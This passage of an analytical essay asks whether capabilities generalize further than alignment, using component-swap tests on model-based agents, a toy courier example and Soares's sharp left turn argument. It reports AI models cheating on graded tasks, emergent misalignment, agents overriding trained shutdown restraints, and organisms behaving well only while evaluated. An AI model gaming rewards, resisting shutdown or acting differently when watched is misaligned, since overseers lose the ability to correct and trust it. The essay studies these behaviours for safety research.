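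How much damage an error does can also depend on how many plans the planner searches. Jia and colleagues analyse a planner that picks the highest-scoring of N plans, where each score contains a random error of typical size σ. If the plans are about equally good and the errors are independent and bell-shaped, the chosen plan's score is too high by about σ√(2 ln N), which is 3.4σ for 300 plans and 4.3σ for 9,000. A more thorough search is more likely to find the plan that the model overrates most, so a fixed amount of regret can't be attributed to the model's errors alone.

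### Obstacles to swapping parts

In the courier example, a correct transition model is easy to write down. A learned model is harder to replace because it predicts the next state in the agent's internal representation, which no simulator outputs. Researchers therefore carry out the actions in the real environment or a simulator and pass the resulting images through the agent's encoder. This replaces the model's predictions, but any faults in the encoder remain.

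Min and colleagues located the problem in several tasks by replacing the agent's predicted outcomes with encodings of the real ones. They measured how well the agent's ranking of plans agreed with the plans' physical results, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. In a task that involved moving a jointed arm, the replacement raised agreement from 0.464 to 0.975, so nearly all the error came from the predictions. In the block-pushing task, agreement rose from 0.193 to only 0.631. In a task with a cube, it stayed near zero even with real outcomes, which suggests a fault in the encoder or in how the agent compares a state with its goal. An encoder fault can't be assigned to either the transition model or the reward model, since both depend on the encoder's output.

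Joint training also makes it harder to tell which component caused a failure. When the modules of an agent like MuZero learn together, each adapts to the others' outputs. Engineers can't simply swap in a better transition model from another agent, because the reward model was trained on a different encoding of states. If they retrain the reward model on the new encoding, they have changed two components and can't tell which change helped.

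A planner or policy may also have adapted to its model's errors. If the model wrongly predicted trouble on some route, the agent would rarely have taken it, and its value estimates there may be poor, as Hamrick and colleagues suspected for rarely taken actions. With a correct model, the agent would consider that route and rely on those estimates, which could explain why true dynamics sometimes make an agent worse. Swapping a component without retraining shows what would have prevented this failure, while letting the planner or policy retrain after the swap shows which component limits what the agent could learn to do.

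### Holding the reward predictor fixed in Atari

*Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (Kim, 2026) avoids some of these obstacles by keeping the modules separate from the start. The study uses 100,000 recorded steps from each of 26 Atari games. One encoder, trained separately, turns the images from all the games into codes. For each game, Kim trained transition models with between 2 and 96 layers, and a separate network to predict rewards. The policies learned entirely inside the transition models. Each game's reward predictor stayed the same across transition models, so differences in the policies' scores should come from the transition models.

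The policies from the best transition models had a median score of 0.770, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the expert that supplied the recordings. Kim compared two sizes of transition model in four games. In Amidar and Qbert, the smaller, 12-layer model predicted new recordings better and produced a better policy. In DemonAttack, the larger model was better on both measures. In KungFuMaster, the two sizes predicted about equally well and produced about equally good policies. Prediction error was therefore a good guide to performance in these games, unlike in several of the tasks that Min and colleagues studied. The comparison is easier here because both models are versions of the same module, tested in the same game with the same encoder and units.

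Kim also found that policies tended to do better in games where the reward predictor was more accurate, with a correlation of 0.414. Kim suggests that the reward predictor was often the cause when policies fell short. This evidence is weaker because the study never changed the reward predictor within a game, and games with rewards that are hard to predict may also be hard to play or simulate. A swap test would have to improve the reward predictor without changing the transition model.

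The choice of reward predictor is another example of why the number of errors is a poor measure of harm. Kim selected predictors that rarely predicted a reward where there was none, even if they missed some real rewards. Missing a real reward usually does less damage, because a policy that trains on imagined experience can learn to collect a false reward over and over, which Kim calls exploiting a "delusion".

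Even this design does not keep the reward errors constant. During policy training the fixed predictor scores imagined codes, and a worse transition model may produce more codes that the predictor scores wrongly, like the malformed explosions in Talvitie's Shooter experiment. Some of the benefit of a better transition model could therefore come from more accurate rewards.

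## What each version of the thesis predicts for the components

Swap tests measure how much regret each component causes, but the sentence "capabilities generalize further than alignment" doesn't specify what those measurements should look like. People who use it make at least four different claims:

- The cost claim: after a given shift, errors in the reward model lose more return than errors in the transition model and the planner.
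- The correction claim: experience corrects an agent's false beliefs but not its wrong goals.
- The convergence claim: separate training runs arrive at the same knowledge but not at the same goals.
- The override claim: as an agent grows more capable, it stops respecting the restraints that training gave it.

An agent could fit one of these claims and contradict the others, and they don't all require the same division of the agent.

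### Which errors cost more

The main argument that a wrong objective does more harm than a wrong belief is that a wrong belief tends to spoil the agent's plan, whereas an agent with a wrong objective can still plan well towards the wrong end. The agent that skilfully followed the anti-expert scored far below zero, when it could have scored about 0 by standing still. Supporters of the thesis also argue that a learner that favours simple explanations should get the dynamics right more often than the objective, because fairly simple laws govern how the world behaves, but nobody has found a comparably short description of what people value.

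Ngo and colleagues describe a case that seems to fit, from the work of Langosco and colleagues. Agents earned rewards for opening boxes, each of which took one key. Training had more boxes than keys. When the test reversed this, the agents still competently collected keys, most of which they couldn't use. The rules for keys and boxes had not changed, so the lost reward seems to come from a wrong objective. The agents had no reward model, so nobody could confirm this by replacing it.

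The cost claim therefore needs an agent with a replaceable reward model. It also needs the planner in the same bundle as the transition model, since the claim sets reward errors against everything else that could go wrong. When two faults interact, no single figure gives the regret that each one caused. With only two bundles, however, the comparison between them has a definite answer. Let L_c be the regret that remains after engineers repair only the transition model and planner, and L_r the regret that remains after they repair only the reward model. The reward repair then removes more regret than the other repair by

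L_c − L_r

This holds whether engineers compare the two repairs as first or last steps, so the two Shapley values differ by the same amount. The cost claim predicts a positive difference.

But the sign of the difference depends on the shift. The courier loses 4 through its transition model when the flood weakens the bridge, and 4 through its reward model when the desk changes. If a share p of the test cases are floods and the rest are desk changes, the average difference is 4(1 − 2p). This is positive only when p is below one half, so an experimenter could get either answer by choosing the mixture.

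Desk changes are also an unfair test, because the designers change their minds and no reward model could have predicted that. A fairer test would keep the intended objective fixed and change only the world. The courier's original mishaps do this, but they favour neither side, because the courier loses 9 when the flood carries the bridge away and 9 when the customer waits only behind the south gate. To get a meaningful result, researchers would have to fix a family of shifts before seeing how the agents performed, for instance by generating new levels with the program that made the training levels. If the average difference were negative, and stayed negative as the agents became more capable, the cost claim would be wrong for that family.

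Some sceptics expect this, and argue that alignment is likely to generalize further than capabilities. They observe that the reward model used to train a language model is often just a small layer on top of a large network, takes little effort to train, and often seems to judge new answers better than the policy can produce them. More generally, checking is easier than finding. Verifying a proof takes less work than discovering one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it.

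But this evidence compares reward models with policies, not with transition models. A policy has to plan as well as draw on knowledge of the world, so one that lags behind its reward model may have excellent knowledge but poor search. Even for a courier with a perfect map, recognizing that a parcel has reached the south gate is easier than working out a route there. The sceptics' evidence therefore counts against the cost claim if planning belongs with capabilities, but it has little bearing on a comparison between the reward model and the transition model alone. The small size of the reward layer isn't strong evidence either, because the layer uses features that the large network has already learned.

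Pretraining on human text does support the sceptics on one point. According to Transformer's news article *No, alignment isn’t solved*, leading AI researchers were still debating in 2019 whether AI could ever understand human values. The article quotes the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who thinks language models now get this understanding from pretraining. A model-based agent built on a pretrained language model would already have the concepts that a good reward model needs. The reward model would still have to use them, which is why Soares does not count good answers to moral questions as evidence of alignment.

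The sceptics also point out that a reward model can be cautious, treating any outcome it is uncertain about as bad. Suppose the courier has only delivered to the north gate and therefore gives the south gate 0. After the flood it values the bridge at 5 and the road at 0, so it takes the bridge and loses 4. The loss is real, but it comes only from missed deliveries. Regret is the same for a missed opportunity as for damage of the same size, so a researcher worried about catastrophe should also record how low the return falls. Caution works only if the reward model can detect that a situation is unfamiliar. The sceptics concede that a policy trained directly against a reward model may find situations that the model misjudges, especially when the policy is the larger network.

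### What experience corrects

Yudkowsky's remark that reality corrects wrong beliefs but not wrong utility functions is about what happens after a shift. It could be true of an agent whose transition model starts out much worse than its reward model, as long as the transition model improves and the reward model does not.

Supporters of the correction claim give the example of a model that, because of an accident in its training data, tends to start the answer to any logarithm problem with a 2. Sooner or later it uses such an answer in a program or an engineering calculation and the result makes no sense. The model can then trace the mistake and drop the habit without help from its trainers. If flawed feedback has instead taught the model to like making people dependent on it, the model may notice this, but whether it objects depends on what it already wants, and it won't learn from a failed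 calculation that the desire is a mistake.

Supporters add that almost any training teaches some skill. A model trained by mistake on Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather records will still become more knowledgeable. Training a model to share its designers' values takes much more precision, because it can learn those values only from feedback about them.

Engineers can easily design a test of the correction claim whose setup determines the result. If they change the courier's world, cut off its payments and let it keep learning from what it sees, its transition model will improve but its reward model will have nothing to learn from, so the claim will be true by construction. If they keep supplying correct payments, the reward model receives the answers and the claim is false by construction. A fair test has to withhold the payments but leave evidence about the intended objective in the agent's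 observations.

Suppose the customer now waits only behind the south gate, and the courier knows this. It is 99% confident that a parcel behind either gate counts as a delivery, and gives 1% to the possibility that only a parcel with the customer counts. After some deliveries to the north gate, it sees an engineer pick up the parcel and carry it round to the south. It would expect to see this 10% of the time if either gate counted, and 90% of the time if only the customer counted. Each retrieval therefore divides the odds in favour of "either gate" by nine:

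| | Probability that either gate counts | Bridge | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.99 | 9.9 | 9 |
| After one retrieval | 0.92 | 9.2 | 9 |
| After two retrievals | 0.55 | 5.5 | 9 |

After two retrievals the courier switches to the road, although it has received no payments. A courier with an ordinary reward model would see the same engineer and learn to predict that parcels at the north gate often move, but it would still assign 10 to entering the gate.

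The courier in the table can correct its objective only because somebody gave it a rule linking the engineer's behaviour to what counts as a delivery. Supporters of the correction claim could fairly reply that this rule is itself a piece of alignment, and that they don't expect training to produce such rules by default. An agent that had learned the rule would be a more convincing counterexample. Researchers could train an agent in many worlds with different objectives, where the behaviour of bystanders predicts payments that arrive late, then move it to a new world where the payments never arrive and run swap tests at intervals. The correction claim would be false for this agent if the regret due to its reward model fell as fast as the regret due to its transition model. As a control, researchers could repeat the test in a world where the bystanders act at random, and there the reward model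 should not improve.

One objection to the claim is that developers keep giving feedback. They continue to collect data about people's preferences, and that data counts against errors in a model's conduct much as observations of the world count against false beliefs. *Transformer* quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, as saying that developers can improve their safeguards gradually along with their models. The usual reply is that feedback corrects only the problems that people notice.

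The claim also overstates how reliably experience corrects beliefs. A courier that wrongly believes a sound bridge fails half the time will always take the road instead and never discover its mistake. Experience tests the beliefs an agent acts on, and the agent's goals influence which those are.

The effect of human feedback on an agent depends on how much the agent learns on its own. Mathematicians locked in a building with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, because they can generate ideas, judge which ones make sense, and build on those. A program that plays chess against itself can use the rules to determine who won, and one that searches for proofs can test them with a proof checker. An agent that could do this in every field would keep discovering new options, and so keep entering situations that no one had trained it for. It could find out whether its ideas worked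 by trying them, but this would not show it whether its designers liked the results.

The courier might discover, for example, that it can throw a parcel from the junction over the south wall in a single step. Suppose its reward model gives 10 for any parcel behind the south gate, because the courier has never encountered a smashed one. After the flood, the courier values the throw at 10, the road at 9 and the bridge at 5, so it throws the parcel, and its designers get 0 instead of 9. Its transition model correctly predicts where the parcel will land, and before the discovery the courier safely took the road using the same reward model. An experiment with a single shift imposed from outside, like the flood, would not reveal this kind of failure.

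If people were involved at every step, they could rule out throwing as soon as the courier proposed it. People can judge an option they couldn't have invented, just as someone can oppose engineered plagues without knowing how to make one. People who expect alignment to generalize well often have this close supervision in mind, while those who expect it to fail are usually thinking of agents that learn on their own for a long time. Some of their disagreement is about how developers will use AI, which no test of an agent's components can settle.

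### What separate training runs have in common

Soares proposes that capabilities form an attractor well in which the objective is a free parameter. If he is right, agents from different training runs should resemble each other more in what they know than in what they want. He compares the lessons of intelligence to the laws of arithmetic, which underlie every fact about adding up and sharing out bags of apples.

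Researchers could test this by training many agents from different random starting points and comparing their components off-distribution. They could compare the plans that the components produce, but not the raw outputs, because each run learns its own encoding of states and two reward functions that differ by shaping lead to the same behaviour. They would pair each run's transition model and encoder with a correct reward model and a standard planner, and each run's reward model with correct dynamics and the same planner. They could then measure how often two runs choose different plans and how much the difference reduces return.

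Agreement between runs is not the same as alignment, though. Suppose the designers value a parcel at the north gate at 5 and one at the south gate at 10, and two training methods produce four couriers each. All eight couriers have learned the correct payment for the south gate, but not for the north:

| Learned payment at the north gate | Average | Variance | Couriers that take the bridge | Average regret |
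|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0, 2, 8, 10 | 5 | 17 | 1 | 1 |

The four couriers that agree perfectly do worse than the four that disagree. Their average squared error is 25, all from the distance between their average and the intended payment, whereas the other group's error is 17, all from the spread. Similarly, if every CoinRun agent learned to move right, their goals would converge but all be wrong. Soares's wording allows for this, since he denies only that anything comparably strong pulls an AI's objectives towards the ones its designers prefer. A test should therefore report the spread between runs separately from their distance to the intended objective. The claim would be hard to defend if reward models from different runs came as close to the intended objective off-distribution as the transition models came to the real dynamics.

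The main objection is that where training data are missing, an agent's beliefs are as undetermined as its goals. Two couriers that never took the road in training may disagree about where it leads as well as about the reward at the south gate. If their transition models matched each other more closely than their reward models did, that might only be because the training data contained more information about the dynamics than about the objective. It is hard to see how anyone could equalize the two amounts of information.

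A more practical test would track how much the models disagree as training becomes more varied. A courier who delivers for ten customers learns about the same roads from all of them, but learns from each customer's payments only what that customer wants. On Soares's account, adding tasks should steadily reduce disagreement between transition models, but should reduce disagreement between reward models only when the new tasks bear on the intended objective. If both kinds of disagreement fell together regardless of what the new tasks rewarded, that would be evidence against the account.

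Experiments with language models suggest that motives may have attractors of their own. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code, after which it became immoral in general, for instance recommending theft as a way to make money. In follow-up work, a model trained to use 19th-century names for birds began to express 19th-century opinions about women. Some researchers, including Yudkowsky, speculated that this was good news, because training a model on a few examples of good conduct might likewise make it good in general, by drawing on a concept of goodness it learned in pretraining.

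Later results complicate this hope. In August 2026 Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, many of which encouraged cheating. According to Astral Codex Ten, the model cheated freely on graded tasks but behaved no worse than the ordinary model elsewhere, and still refused to help with a terrorist plot. It stopped refusing such requests when the prompt said that the task would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. The training had changed how the model behaved on graded tasks, including ethical questions presented as graded tasks, but not its conduct as a whole.

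These experiments are evidence that trained motives can generalise, sometimes very widely, in patterns set by pretraining. They are weaker evidence about convergence, because models that start from the same pretrained network are not independent runs. The evidence is also entirely behavioural, since a language model has no separate reward model to remove and compare.

### Whether restraints survive growing capability

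The override claim is the closest to what Soares calls the sharp left turn. He expects trained habits such as accepting shutdown to be "steamrolled" when the system becomes able to reason about its interests, much as a better understanding of arithmetic corrects old mistakes. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, and the more capable it is, the more clearly it can recognize that reason and act on it.

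*Sharp Left Turn*, a review of Soares's essay, complains that many readers miss this part of the argument and treat the turn as a simple observation that capabilities have generalized better so far. The review suggests how the change might come about during training:

1. At first the network contains a loose collection of rules of thumb, which together roughly serve some set of goals.
2. Training adjusts the network towards better performance, and the parts that pursue goals more coherently perform better, so they gain influence.
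3. Eventually a coherent agent replaces the loose collection, either gradually or in a sudden switch.
4. The new agent stores its goals differently, and nothing in the training signal favours an agent with the goals that the collection used to serve.

The reviewer admits to not having worked on the problem and offers these steps as intuitions, without an experiment. The steps still show that a test would need the restraint to be somewhere that further training can change it.

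An agent that plans with a frozen reward model therefore can't show that growing capability replaces a restraint. If the courier's reward model penalises ignoring a supervisor, the penalty will be the same size after the courier's transition model improves, and a better planner will take it into account more effectively. The courier may find a way round the penalty, as it found a way round the road by throwing the parcel, but its objective will not have changed.

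It can show the related effect that Ngo and colleagues warn of, in which a better transition model makes an agent with a biased reward model do worse. Suppose the north gate is worth 5 to the designers but the reward model gives it 10. The bridge is sound, but the transition model wrongly predicts that it holds only half the time. The courier values the bridge at 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the road at 9, so it takes the road and earns 9, the best possible result. Now suppose it watches other robots cross, and its estimate gradually improves:

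| Estimated chance that the bridge holds | Bridge | Road | Choice | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 9 | road | 9 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 9 | road | 9 |
| 0.89 | 8.9 | 9 | road | 9 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 9 | bridge | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 9 | bridge | 5 |

The improvement is gradual, but the return falls abruptly once the estimate passes 0.9. The courier's reward model was wrong all along, but a mistake about the bridge had kept the error harmless. Someone who saw only the courier's behaviour would think a well-aligned agent had suddenly turned bad as it became more capable. Inspecting the reward model before the return fell would have revealed the problem. If the override claim is right, such an inspection would not help, because the wrong goal would not yet exist.

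Agents like MuZero come a little closer to a real test, because their policy prior can hold a restraint that their reward model lacks. Suppose designers have trained the courier to avoid a sound bridge while a red flag is flying, and the training has given the policy prior a strong habit of choosing the road but added no penalty to the reward model. In a short search, the courier follows the habit and takes the road. More simulations reduce the habit's influence, so in a long enough search the courier finds that the bridge is worth 10 and takes it despite the flag. More planning has overridden a trained restraint without further training. This would not happen if the restraint were in the reward model, so the result depends as much on where designers put the restraint as on capability.

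A full test of the override claim would start with agents that already stop on command and train them further. One group would train on harder tasks that made them more capable. A control group would get the same amount of training on familiar tasks, because any further training can erase old habits. Researchers would then check whether the agents in each group still stopped on command, both when stopping lost them no reward and when it lost them a lot. The override claim predicts that only the more capable group will become disobedient, and mainly when obeying means losing a lot of reward. If both groups became equally disobedient, the cause would be ordinary forgetting. If the more capable group kept obeying even when it lost a lot of reward by doing so, the claim would be wrong for those agents.

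Even this test could be misleading if the agents could tell they were being tested. Ngo and colleagues mention digital organisms that evolved to recognize when they were being evaluated and paused their unwanted behaviour until the evaluation ended.

Critics of the thesis doubt that capability and restraint conflict so deeply. They argue that techniques for training models to follow instructions have carried over well from one generation of models to the next, and that ordinary engineering fixed the problems that came up. This evidence is limited because each improvement so far has been fairly small, and Soares expects restraints to hold until capabilities generalize much further. The critics also suggest choosing an alignment technique and a capability improvement at random, applying both, and measuring whether the improvement makes the alignment technique less effective. Researchers could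 run this experiment on model-based agents by combining several ways of training a restraint with a longer planning horizon, a larger transition model or more simulations.

### Evolution, and what would change Soares's mind

Soares gives human evolution as a large-scale example of capabilities outrunning alignment. Natural selection shaped people for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly their success in passing on their genes, by making them enjoy food and sex rather than care about fitness. When people became able to reason about reproduction, they did not adopt it as their goal. They invented condoms, and would resist anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food.

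Critics object that evolution is too unlike AI training to support the conclusion. Evolution adjusts genes once in a generation, while a brain that makes two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years. In other animals, nearly all of that learning is lost when the individual dies. Human culture preserves some of it, and even if it kept only one part in 10,000, it would accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. On this account, human abilities rose suddenly because culture began to preserve learning that used to be lost. AI developers don't discard their models' learning in this way, so the critics expect no similar leap in AI.

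The critics also deny that evolution shows a failure to generalize. They argue that each brain learns afresh from rewards such as pleasure and pain in the environment where it lives, so a person born today did not train on the savannah and then move to a city. The mismatch between these rewards and genetic fitness corresponds to a specification error in a reward model, because the signal itself differs from the supposed objective. If they are right, the analogy doesn't show that a reward model learned from a good signal will fail off-distribution.

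A revised version of the analogy avoids some of these objections. In it, a designer gave people their drives 100,000 years ago and has only now come back to look. She finds ice cream, video games and drugs that suppress the hunger she gave them. People created these conditions by learning on their own for a long time, which made the gap between their drives and her aims matter much more. It is unclear whether she would be disappointed, since people still have children and have not died out. The revised analogy supports the concern about agents that discover new options unsupervised, but it does not help compare the errors of a transition model and a reward model after a single shift.

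Soares anticipates the complaint that nothing could prove him wrong. He defends his refusal to count good answers to moral questions with a comparison. Chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but this is no reason to think that a more intelligent chimpanzee would give up its hunger in order to pursue genetic fitness. He does name three things that could change his mind:

- A technical understanding of intelligence might undermine his model.
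- AI might pass certain thresholds of capability without a sharp left turn. He can't define these thresholds, but hopes he would recognize them.
- A full superintelligence without a sharp left turn would convince him, but too late to be useful.

He thinks most of the evidence that could give advance warning is already available, so people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late. He acknowledges that this is an inconvenient property of his view.

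Evidence from recent systems bears mainly on the thresholds. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) judges most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. Others have become much more optimistic. Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut an estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The good conduct of current models can't settle this disagreement, because Soares also predicted that AI would look increasingly well aligned before the turn. If he had given such conduct a probability of 90% and a sceptic had given it 95%, observing it would shift the odds in the sceptic's favour by a factor of only about 1.06.

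Experiments on the components of small agents can't provide a threshold either, because these agents' capabilities don't generalize far. But the experiments can contribute to the technical understanding that Soares mentions. If observation corrected reward models as readily as it corrects transition models, that would remove one of the main reasons to expect a sharp left turn, though it would not prove that a far more capable system was safe.

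### Which division can test which claim

The simple mapping separates a transition model from a reward model. This suits the correction and convergence claims, which are about knowledge and goals, but the cost claim also depends on the planner. Successor features and their weights are less useful for all four claims, because the expected visits depend on an old policy and different runs may learn different features. You can't identify the source of an error from behaviour alone, but behaviour is the best guide to whether a restraint has survived, wherever in the agent it was stored.

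| Claim | Transition model / reward model | Transition model and planner / reward model | Successor features / weights | Behaviour only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Partly: omits planning errors | Testable, for a family of shifts fixed in advance | Partly: old goals affect the visit counts | Not testable: shows the loss but not its source |
| Correction | Testable, if observations contain evidence about the intended objective | Testable, on the same condition | Partly: the visit counts also change with the policy | Partly: bets can track the beliefs of agents that accept instructions |
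| Convergence | Testable, by comparing plans made with a standard planner | Testable, but differences in planning skill may hide agreement in knowledge | Only if all runs share the same features | Partly: shows that runs differ but not why |
| Override | Not testable with a frozen reward model | Partly: a longer search can override a restraint in the policy prior | Not testable if engineers set the weights | Testable, with a control group for forgetting |
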